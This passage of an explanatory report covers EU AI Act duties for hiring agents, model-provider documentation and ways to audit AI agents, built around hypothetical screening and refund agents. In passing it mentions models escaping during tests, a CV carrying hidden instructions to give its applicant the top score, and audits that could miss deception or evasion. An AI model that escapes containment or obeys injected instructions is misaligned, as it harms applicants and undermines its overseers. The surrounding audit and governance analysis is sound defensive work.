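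A developer that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the reasons to an authority on request. The July amendment shortened the database entry but kept these duties. An employer that is offered a supposedly "not high-risk" hiring tool should also ask to see the reasons.

The European Commission had to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The law firm Paul, Weiss still described them as drafts in July. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says they will not be binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to follow them.

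### What applies on 6 December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duties | Start date | In force on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy; bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for new bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Yes |
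| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market at that point | Yes, for newer models |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content | Yes |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

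The literacy duty is now easy to meet because companies have to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The logistics company could comply by training its recruiters without checking whether they can spot a wrong score.

The Act already bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The company should assume that the ban also covers scoring an applicant's facial expressions in a video interview.

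The rules on incident reports and on explaining decisions will, in practice, start to apply to a hiring agent in December 2027. They belong to a chapter that has applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until then.

Some agents will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If the software firm lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

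This exemption suits an agent less well than a machine that stays the same for years. Replacing the agent's model or letting it reject applicants without review would plausibly be a significant change, but the Act does not define the term. A developer could launch early and then describe each upgrade as minor. The employer should ask for the date of the first sale and a dated list of changes since then.

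Data protection and discrimination law already apply to the agent, whatever its status under the AI Act.

### The documents for a hiring agent

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full Act with the July changes marked. The main documents and messages for the screening agent would be as follows.

| Article | Document or message | Who produces it | Main reader |
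|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management records, including residual risks | Software firm | Authorities |
| 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation | Software firm | Authorities |
| 12 | Logs | The agent, automatically | Software firm, employer and authorities |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Software firm | Employer |
| 14 | Oversight measures | Software firm designs them; employer assigns people | Recruiters |
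| 26 | Notices that the employer uses the agent | Employer | Workers, their representatives and applicants |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers only | Authorities |
| 50 | Notice that a person is dealing with an AI | Software firm builds it in | Applicants who exchange messages with the agent |
| 73 | Serious incident report | Software firm | Authorities |

All of these except the Article 50 notice wait until December 2027 for this agent.

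### What the software firm has to write down

**Risk management (Article 9).** The firm must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat this throughout the system's life. The assessment has to start with harm to people, whereas the IBM developers mostly ranked risks by damage to their products.

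The firm has to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act does not set a limit, but the firm has to test the agent against measures and probability thresholds that it chose beforehand. Suppose it tests the agent on 1,000 past applicants whom experts consider qualified:

| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long career break | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
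| Career break of over a year | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The agent passes if the firm's only threshold is 5% for all applicants. But people with a career break are four times as likely to lose a fair chance, and many may have been caring for children or recovering from an illness. An authority should check which groups the firm set thresholds for, and whether it set them before seeing the results.

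Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data. The July amendment lets developers and deployers use it for this purpose in exceptional cases, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The firm should keep the test results, because nobody will be able to repeat the test on the same data after it is deleted.

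**Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** Before selling the agent, the firm has to describe its purpose, design, data, tests, oversight measures and risk management. Annex IV also requires a description of how the system interacts with outside software, which for an agent should include every tool it can use. The firm keeps the documentation up to date and available to authorities for ten years after the agent goes on the market. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

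Article 11 gives neither the employer nor the applicants a right to see this file. The firm also assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside certifier. The file may therefore go unread outside the firm unless an authority asks for it.

**Logs (Article 12).** The agent has to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for some biometric systems. For the screening agent, a useful log would show the model version, the pages it opened, the applicant's answers, the score and any changes a recruiter made.

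The firm and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If an applicant suspects discrimination after eight months, the logs of how the agent treated her may already have been deleted, even though documents about how it should work are kept for ten years. The employer should keep logs longer if applicants have more than six months to bring a claim, and should justify the longer period under data protection law.

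### What the employer and recruiters receive

**Instructions for use (Article 13).** The instructions must cover the agent's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also explain the oversight measures, any changes the firm has already planned and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Buyers would get much of the information that Staufer and colleagues could not find publicly for enterprise agents, although the firm would not have to publish it.

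The firm has to report results for particular groups only "when appropriate", so it might mention the 4% error rate and leave out the 10%. The employer should ask for results by group before it signs the contract.

**Human oversight (Article 14).** The firm has to design the agent so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the employer has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

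The Act does not require a person to approve every action, but it does not define what counts as effective oversight for a particular job. A recruiter who checks only the 20 invited applicants will not find a good applicant among the 580 the agent left out.

A random sample of those applications would help. If the agent had wrongly rejected 5% of them, a recruiter who read 30 would have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one mistake:

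1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

This assumes that the recruiter recognises the mistake. The recruiter should therefore judge the applications before seeing the agent's scores.

### What workers and applicants have to be told

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official page on deployers' duties, sets out two separate notices. Under one, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. Current employees who apply for a promotion through the agent would be affected workers. The recruiters who operate it may not be, unless it also monitors their work.

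A different paragraph of the Act covers outside applicants. The employer has to inform them if the agent makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Neither paragraph requires the employer to disclose error rates or residual risks. A notice such as "We use an AI system to help assess applications" might be enough, though an applicant couldn't learn from it what to check.

Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on an Annex III system can get, on request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also lists a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Applicants can't use either right effectively if they don't know that an agent was involved.

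Article 50 is narrower but already applies. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction. Enterprise platforms have generally left their customers to give this notice, but developers should no longer rely on that in the EU.

Because the start dates differ, an applicant who answers the agent's questions on 6 December 2026 must be told that an AI sent them, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to tell her if the agent ranks her without sending a message.

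The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may already require it. It generally restricts significant decisions that are fully automated, and requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and the logic involved. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to the agent's ranking if recruiters nearly always follow it.

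The company could satisfy several of these duties better with one specific message: "An AI agent wrote these questions and will score your answers. A recruiter can change the result. Write to this address if you want a person to review your application." It should send this only if a person will do the review.

### When a deployer has to assess fundamental rights

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It therefore does not apply to the logistics company's use of the agent. A public hospital that used the same agent to hire nurses would have to carry out the assessment before first using it.

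The hospital would describe how it will use the agent and how often, who could be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also explain how people will oversee the agent and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then has to report the results to the market surveillance authority and keep the assessment up to date.

The amendment lets deployers refer to, or copy from, their data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but the hospital should check whether the copied text covers all the relevant risks. An assessment that focuses on who can read applicants' medical details may not cover whether the agent rejects disabled nurses more often than other applicants.

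### Reporting a serious incident

Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory screening could therefore qualify even if nobody is injured, though it would fall outside California's SB 53.

An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The software firm must then report the incident to the authority. Jones Walker, a US law firm, gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the incident. The 15-day deadline would normally apply to discrimination, and the shorter ones apply to deaths, widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

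Since July, the right authority also depends on who made the model. If one company or group makes both the model and the agent, the developer generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. A software firm that builds its agent on another company's model reports to a national authority. The employer should find out which authority is responsible before anything goes wrong.

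As under California's law, the deadline depends on when a company becomes aware of an incident. But Article 72 also requires the company to collect and analyse information about how its high-risk system performs after sale. A company that never looked for discrimination could breach this duty even if it had no incident to report. This matters in hiring because a single rejected applicant can't see that the agent rejects people like her more often.

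Latham & Watkins report that the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 explains what counts as a serious incident and includes a reporting template. The draft gives the old start date of August 2026. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply.

According to Eduverse, fines for breaking most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Supplying misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%.

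### Informing people and consulting them

Article 26 requires an employer only to inform people, which it can do by sending them a message. Consulting them means giving them a chance to respond before the employer decides. The logistics company has to look to other laws for rules on consultation, and those laws already apply.

| Law | What the company has to do | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
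| AI Act, Article 26 | Inform workers, their representatives and applicants | The notice, its date and its recipients |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Seek the views of affected people or their representatives, where appropriate | The views, the company's response, or its reasons for not asking |
| Directive 2002/14/EC | Inform and consult employees' representatives about major changes to work | The information provided, their opinion and the company's reply |
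| German works council law | Obtain consent to guidelines for selecting applicants | The signed agreement |

The GDPR rule on seeking people's views is part of the data protection impact assessment, which the company probably needs for an agent that systematically scores people. The company must seek views only "where appropriate", which gives it some discretion, and the rule also lets it protect commercial interests and security. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in 2017 that organisations record why they did not seek people's views, or why they went ahead despite those views.

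From December 2027, the AI Act will connect the two assessments by requiring the employer to use the software firm's instructions in its data protection assessment, if it has to carry one out. If the instructions mention the 10% error rate for people with career breaks, the employer can ask recent applicants about that problem rather than how they feel about AI in general. It may need to approach former applicants or a disability organisation, because applicants seldom have their own representatives.

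The 2002 directive defines consultation as an exchange of views and the establishment of dialogue. It applies to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. Replacing most of the recruiters' screening work would probably require consultation, but a short trial for one vacancy might not.

In Germany, a company must get its works council, which represents employees, to consent to guidelines for selecting applicants, rather than just consult it. This still applies when an AI helps to draw up the guidelines. The AI Act allows countries to keep laws that protect workers better than it does. The Hamburg works council could use its right of consent to demand the agent's results by group, which Article 26 does not entitle it to see.

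### What model providers give the AI Office and developers

The software firm also depends on the company that trained its model for information. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to developers that build on them. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that shows one way to comply.

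The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", which means they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk for a model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its autonomy or its access to tools, both of which are relevant to agents.

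| Document under the Code | Main reader | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | AI Office on request; developers receive a part of it | How the model works, how the provider trained it, and its intended uses and limits |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | How the provider assesses systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and assigns responsibility |
| Model Report | AI Office | The risks of one model, the tests and safeguards, and why the provider considers it safe enough to release |
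| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | What happened, the harm and the provider's response |

The provider normally submits the Model Report by the time it releases the model, and updates the report when something undermines the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report resembles a system card, but it can include details for a regulator that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The public may get a summary.

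The software firm does not receive the full Model Report either, so it has to rely on the documentation for developers. Under the Code, it can ask for further information it needs to build its product or comply with the Act. For example, it could ask how well the model resists instructions hidden in a CV, such as an instruction to give that applicant the highest score.

From December 2027, the firm will also need a written agreement with suppliers of important parts of its high-risk agent, including the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the firm needs to comply. A company that breaches this duty can be fined, so the software firm should have more leverage than the IBM developer who could not get a colleague's tool fixed.

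Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who manages systemic risk inside the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that the provider must assign and describe in its framework. The right-hand column uses Anthropic's test incidents to illustrate what each might involve, but does not describe how Anthropic is organised.

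| Responsibility | Usual role | Example: models that escape during tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The board supervises how managers handle risk | Ask why some tests ran without live monitoring |
| Risk ownership | Managers are responsible for risks from their own work | Make sure that each test environment is sealed |
| Support and monitoring | A risk officer helps and challenges those managers | Notice that tests by outside firms are missing from the checks |
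| Risk assurance | Auditors check whether the other arrangements work | Search the records independently for missed cases |

The separation matters because a manager who both owns a risk and audits it is checking their own work. Under Commitment 8, the provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The AI Office would need budgets, meeting records and examples of delayed releases to judge whether these people had any influence.

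Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider that declines must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A software firm should ask its model provider which documents it will supply, rather than assume that every provider follows the Code.

### Do general-purpose agents fit the Act?

The screening agent is easy to classify because the software firm sells it for hiring. But a recruiter might instead upload 200 CVs to a general office agent and ask it to pick the best ten. That agent would then be doing work that the Act lists as high-risk, though its developer may never have intended it for hiring.

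The argument that the Act can handle this relies on two rules. First, a system's intended purpose depends on advertisements and sales statements as well as the instructions. A developer whose advertisement shows its agent ranking applicants would struggle to deny that it intended this use. Second, Article 25 makes a customer the legal provider if the customer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. On this view, someone is always responsible, and lawmakers don't need a new category every time the technology changes.

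The logistics company may be unable to meet these duties, because it would have to produce technical documentation for an agent it did not build and a model it can't inspect. The amended Act requires the original developer to help by supplying documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the developer's terms could therefore leave the logistics company without the documents it needs to comply.

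It is also uncertain whether a single request changes an agent's intended purpose. If it does, many employers could become providers under the Act without noticing, and small employers would find the rules almost impossible to follow. If it doesn't, an employer might avoid the hiring rules by using a general agent for the same task, which would undermine the rules more seriously than the first reading would.

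Frequent changes are another problem. A developer must reassess a high-risk system if an unplanned change affects its compliance or alters its purpose. The developer can plan some changes in advance, but an agent may choose a new tool or write its own code during a task. An assessment that permitted "any tool" would reveal little about the risk. A fixed list of tools would make the assessment meaningful but remove some of the flexibility that makes a general agent useful.

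The official guidance summarised in *AI Agents Fall Under Existing AI System and GPAI Rules* supports using the existing categories, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the recruiter's request. The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside certifiers can apply to assess, but the list creates no duties for developers or deployers. The amendment places it under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", even though another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most current agents.

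The Act therefore works reasonably well for an agent sold for one purpose, but much less well when a customer can set the purpose with a one-sentence instruction. Until the Commission or a court resolves this, a developer that excludes hiring in its terms should also make the agent refuse to rank job applicants. An employer should tell its recruiters which agent they may use for applications and block CV uploads to the others. Otherwise, it may not learn that it has become a provider until a rejected applicant complains.

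## What an auditor would ask to see

The EU AI Act specifies which records companies must keep, but a record proves little until someone independent has checked it. An auditor starts with a company's claim, finds the record that should support it, and tests whether the record is true. Existing standards can show that a company has a procedure for telling people about an agent's risks, but they are much less useful for showing whether those people understood.

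### From a claim to a test

Suppose the retailer claims, "We tell support staff before we change what the refund agent may do." An auditor would need to answer three questions about this.

| Question | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a procedure exist? | A dated document that names who sends the notice, to whom and by when | Read it, then ask the named person to explain it |
| Did the retailer follow it? | The payment software's change history and the notices | Match every change to an earlier notice |
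| Did it work? | Employees' answers and their decisions on test claims | Ask employees what the current limit is, and give them past claims that the agent got wrong |

For the second question, the auditor has to start from the changes and check that each one had a notice. An auditor who starts from the notices will probably find a change for every notice, but will miss any change that had no notice. The auditor should also take the change history directly from the payment software, because a list prepared by the retailer could omit those changes too.

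The third question takes the most work, because a log of approvals can't answer it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is an international standard for how organisations manage the AI they build or use. It defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it against set criteria. The definition includes internal audits, so a customer who hears that the retailer "audits its agent" should ask who carried out the audit.

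| Part of the standard | What the organisation has to do | What an auditor could request from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Interested parties (4.2) | Decide who they are, what they require and which requirements to address | A list that includes customers and support employees |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Assess consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies | A register that covers wrongful refusals as well as wrong payments |
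| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | Get management to accept the residual risks; communicate the necessary controls internally | The signed acceptance, and the message that told staff about the £100 limit |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Assess what the system's use and foreseeable misuse could do to people; document the result | The assessment, with the agent's permissions on that date |
| Communication (7.4) | Decide what to communicate, when, with whom and how | A plan for notices about the agent |
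| Information for interested parties (Annex A.8) | Inform users, let people report harm, and plan how to tell users about incidents | The customer message, the complaints address and the incident plan |

ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.8* describes the aim of the last row as informing users, regulators and the public about what a system does, its risks and its effects. But the standard leaves the organisation a lot of discretion. The organisation has to make its AI policy and controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and it can choose whether to share its impact assessment. It may also exclude Annex A controls if it justifies this in a "statement of applicability", so an auditor interested in communication should read those exclusions first.

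The organisation also sets the boundaries of the management system, so a buyer should check that the refund agent falls within them.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has separate sections on directly affected people, on other interested parties, and on failures and foreseeable misuse. For the refund agent, foreseeable misuse would include a customer splitting a large claim to stay below the limit.

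Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the documents that organisations typically keep under ISO/IEC 42001, including impact assessments, event logs, internal audit reports and competence records. The competence records come closest to proof of understanding, but a training record may show only that an employee attended a course.

### What SOC 2 covers and omits

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's examination of how a service company controls its systems. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year.

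The SOC 2 criteria require the company to give staff and outside parties relevant information about its controls. Processing integrity, if the company includes it, covers whether the system processes transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation, so it could extend to wrong refunds. But the criteria were not written for agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* names prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions as risks outside the scope of existing certifications. A buyer should read the report's description of the system and its list of tests, because a claim of SOC 2 compliance doesn't show whether anyone examined the agent.

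### What AIUC-1 adds

In 2025, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. The standard's July 2026 release has 51 active requirements. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, accredited outside auditors examine the controls of the company seeking certification, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, audits the operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

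AIUC illustrates its approach with a hypothetical agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool.

| Evidence in AIUC's example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Settings that authorise each tool and limit transactions | The control exists |
| Records of tool calls and, if the company chose this control, human approvals | The control operated |
| Independent tests that attempt unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's remit | The control works |
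| A report with the pass criteria, findings, fixes, retests and residual risk | Someone had grounds for approving the agent |

AIUC-1 requires outside tests of tool calls at least every three months. A clean result still has limits. If testers make 100 independent attempts to obtain an unauthorised refund and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that such attempts succeed less than about 3% of the time:

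1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The result also covers only the kinds of attack they tried.

AIUC recommends that auditors rely on execution records, such as inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and the resulting actions. It treats a model's own account of its reasoning as an unverified explanation. Anthropic's July account of its test incidents supports this advice, since it relied heavily on what the models had written and was later withdrawn.

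AIUC-1 requires less evidence about communication. One requirement is to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. myctrl.tools' *Implement AI disclosure mechanisms*, a copy from before the July release, lists the typical evidence as screenshots or recordings, for example of a chat notice or of the agent answering "Are you AI?", and gives a frequency of every 12 months. A screenshot shows that the notice existed on one day, but the retailer may change its agent several times before the next screenshot. None of the 51 requirements mentions testing whether users understood a notice.

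AIUC also warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular deployment is properly configured. The software firm could hold an AIUC-1 certificate even if the retailer set the refund limit at £10,000. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside audits, but this advice is sound and makes the certificate less of a selling point.

### Turning a named risk into a grade

Many frameworks name a risk without explaining how to test for it. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), whose company Eticas audits AI systems, say there are at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and argue that almost all of them only list risks. They show how to get from naming a risk to testing for it, using the leakage of personal data as their example.

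The test puts an email address into the information a model is working with and measures how often the model discloses it. It then repeats the measurement after showing the model examples of such disclosures. The auditor converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and bases the grade, from A to E, on the worst severity.

| Test condition | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0% | 1 |
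| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |
| **Grade** | | **E** |

The average rate of 45% would hide both the perfect result without examples and the near-total failure with three. An auditor could test the refund agent the same way, with an ordinary request, an insistent one and one containing hidden instructions, and report the highest rate of wrong payments.

The figures come from a public benchmark of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about current agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the severity thresholds as a first attempt. They publish the taxonomy's established definitions but keep most of the thresholds private, so another auditor could use the same category and reach a different grade.

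The taxonomy gives agents their own category, partly because the major regulations predate agentic deployment. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, also predates it, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) adopts that text unchanged as a European standard. These rules can still apply to agents, but an auditor has to work out how to test a series of permitted steps that ends in a forbidden payment. AIUC-1's tool tests cover part of this.

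The Eticas method leaves an entry visibly empty when its taxonomy lists a way for a risk to occur but nobody has written a test for it. Doing the same would improve any audit file, because readers could tell whether a risk had passed testing or nobody had examined it.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models.

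| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; extensive internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
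| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, given enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

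An AAL-1 auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for warning people but largely has to take its word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor examines decision records and interviews staff to find out what happened.

The proposal would give auditors access to internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and employees, in proportion to the level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. Auditors should also check that the system they tested is the one in use, because a company might submit its best-behaved product or relax a filter after the test.

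The report should state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It should also list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the report should lapse or lose status when those conditions change. For the refund agent, a conclusion might hold only while the limit is £100 and the model stays the same.

The proposal doesn't cover companies that only deploy agents, and these costs would be far too high for a clothing retailer. The retailer can still adopt the explicit scope and the expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too, so the retailer would depend on audits of its model provider. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI, including two at AIUC, so they have a professional interest in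 more auditing.

### An evidence file for the refund agent

The file below combines ISO/IEC 42001's requirements on interested parties and residual risk, AIUC-1's emphasis on versions and tests, and the evidence that people often approve what they don't understand. No law or standard prescribes this format, and all the entries are invented. The agent launched on 2 March 2026 with a £100 limit.

| Stakeholder | What the retailer told them | Version and date | Proof of receipt | Proof of understanding | What changed in response |
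|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 support employees | The agent pays up to £100 alone; larger claims come to you; emails may contain hidden instructions | Staff notice 1.0, 23 February | All 12 opened it under their own names | All 12 knew the limit; 10 caught both errors in ten past claims | The approval screen now shows when the customer added the card; two employees had more practice |
| Customers | An AI agent wrote this message and can approve refunds of up to £100; write to this address for a person | Message 1.0, 2 March | Mail log shows delivery, not reading | 14 of 20 customers in a trial could explain how to reach a person | Message 1.1, 16 March, puts the address first |
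| Software firm | Thieves can spend gift cards within minutes; returned parcels may wait four days for a scan | Risk note 1.0, 2 February | Reply from a named engineer | The firm's test plan covers both cases | The agent waits five days before treating a parcel as missing |
| Director responsible for the agent | Expect one wrong payment a week, about £40 each; a mass payout is unlikely but possible | Risk summary 1.0, 16 February | Signed acceptance | The director explained when staff should switch the agent off | A lower cap on total daily refunds |
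| Data protection regulator | Nothing; the impact assessment found no remaining high risk | Assessment 1.0, 9 February | Not applicable | Not applicable | The retailer will review this decision when the agent changes |
| Warehouse staff | Nothing yet | None | None | None | **Open: assign an owner** |

The last column keeps the file from being just a list of messages sent. For example, an auditor can check the five-day wait in the software, then ask the warehouse manager whether it solved the problem. The entry for the regulator records a decision and its reason, so nobody has to guess whether the retailer forgot. The blank entry for warehouse staff is useful because it shows a gap the retailer knows about.

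Each entry should link to the original record. The auditor needs the text of staff notice 1.0, since the summary in the table may be clearer than the notice was. *AI System Documentation*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, favours keeping documentation about an AI system throughout development and deployment and for some years afterwards. The retailer should also keep replaced notices, because a dispute over a refund in April will depend on the notice in force then.

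A financial firm would need to add results for different groups of customers to show that it met the Consumer Duty.

### A new limit and an old notice

On 14 September, the retailer raises the refund limit from £100 to £250 but doesn't update the staff notice. A few days later, an employee sees a £180 refund to a card the customer added that morning. She finds it suspicious but assumes a colleague approved it because, according to the notice, every refund above £100 goes to a person.

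An auditor who arrives on 26 October and checks only the evidence file would find a clear notice, 12 named recipients and good test results. The payment software's history reveals the problem:

- **Does a procedure exist?** Yes. It requires a notice to staff before any change to the agent's powers.
- **Did the retailer follow it?** No. The software shows seven changes since launch, but only six have a notice.
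- **Did it work?** No. Nine of the 12 employees still give the limit as £100.

The good results from February are part of the problem, because employees learned a rule that is now wrong. The customer message is also out of date, and the director accepted the residual risk when the agent could pay only £100 on a claim. The auditor should check every entry that relied on the £100 limit.

The existing schemes could easily miss this failure.

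| Scheme | What it might find |
|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether someone authorised the change to the software; the missing notice only if the examiner tests that procedure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The missing notice, if an auditor compares changes with the retailer's own communication plan |
| AIUC-1 | Whether someone approved the change and whether the agent stays below £250; it could pass both checks |

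AIUC lists changes to transaction authority and approval thresholds among the events that should lead to a targeted reassessment. That would prompt the retailer to review the new limit, but the retailer would find the outdated notice only if the reassessment also covered what people had been told.

A new notice would correct what employees believe without removing the cause. ISO/IEC defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again. The retailer could configure the payment software to reject a new limit until someone attaches a notice, but a hurried manager could attach the old one. It would be safer to show the current limit on the employees' screen, directly from the payment software, and to ask staff the question again a week after each change.

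A useful finding would specify what the auditor checked, what was wrong and what remains unknown. For example, an auditor might write, "We compared all seven changes to the agent's powers between 2 March and 26 October with the staff notices. There was no notice for the increase on 14 September, and when asked, nine of 12 employees gave the old limit. We did not examine the underlying model."

### The danger of rewarding paperwork

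Thorough documentation can make a poor agent look safe, and a company that knows what auditors count may produce more of that without improving anything else. Brundage and colleagues take this danger seriously, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that people optimise for a measure once it becomes a target. They also cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for their revenue.

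One proposal is for auditors to choose their own methods and look for weaknesses, as penetration testers do. A non-profit oversight body, with standards subject to government approval, would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors' pay would never depend on the result, and the proposal also calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay.

These measures would do more about careless or compromised auditors than about weak criteria. If the criteria require only a screenshot of a notice, even an excellent auditor may check nothing else. Companies and standards bodies should therefore add the third question, whether the communication worked, to the criteria. The retailer could coach its employees on the limit the day before an audit, but it can't easily prepare them for false claims that arrive unannounced among the real ones.

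Paperwork is still necessary. The auditor found the missing notice only because the payment software had recorded the change and the retailer had kept its notices. The better test can also be quick, since asking 12 employees one question takes less time than filing 12 signed forms.

### Keeping secrets in an audit

Full disclosure could help attackers and competitors. AIUC-1 itself requires companies to limit the public release of technical details, alongside its requirements for transparency.

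The usual reply is to give different readers different versions. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* supports sharing some information with everyone and sensitive information only with groups trusted to protect it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standardised summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

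Auditors can also work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, or use secure computing environments that protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems that were not in production.

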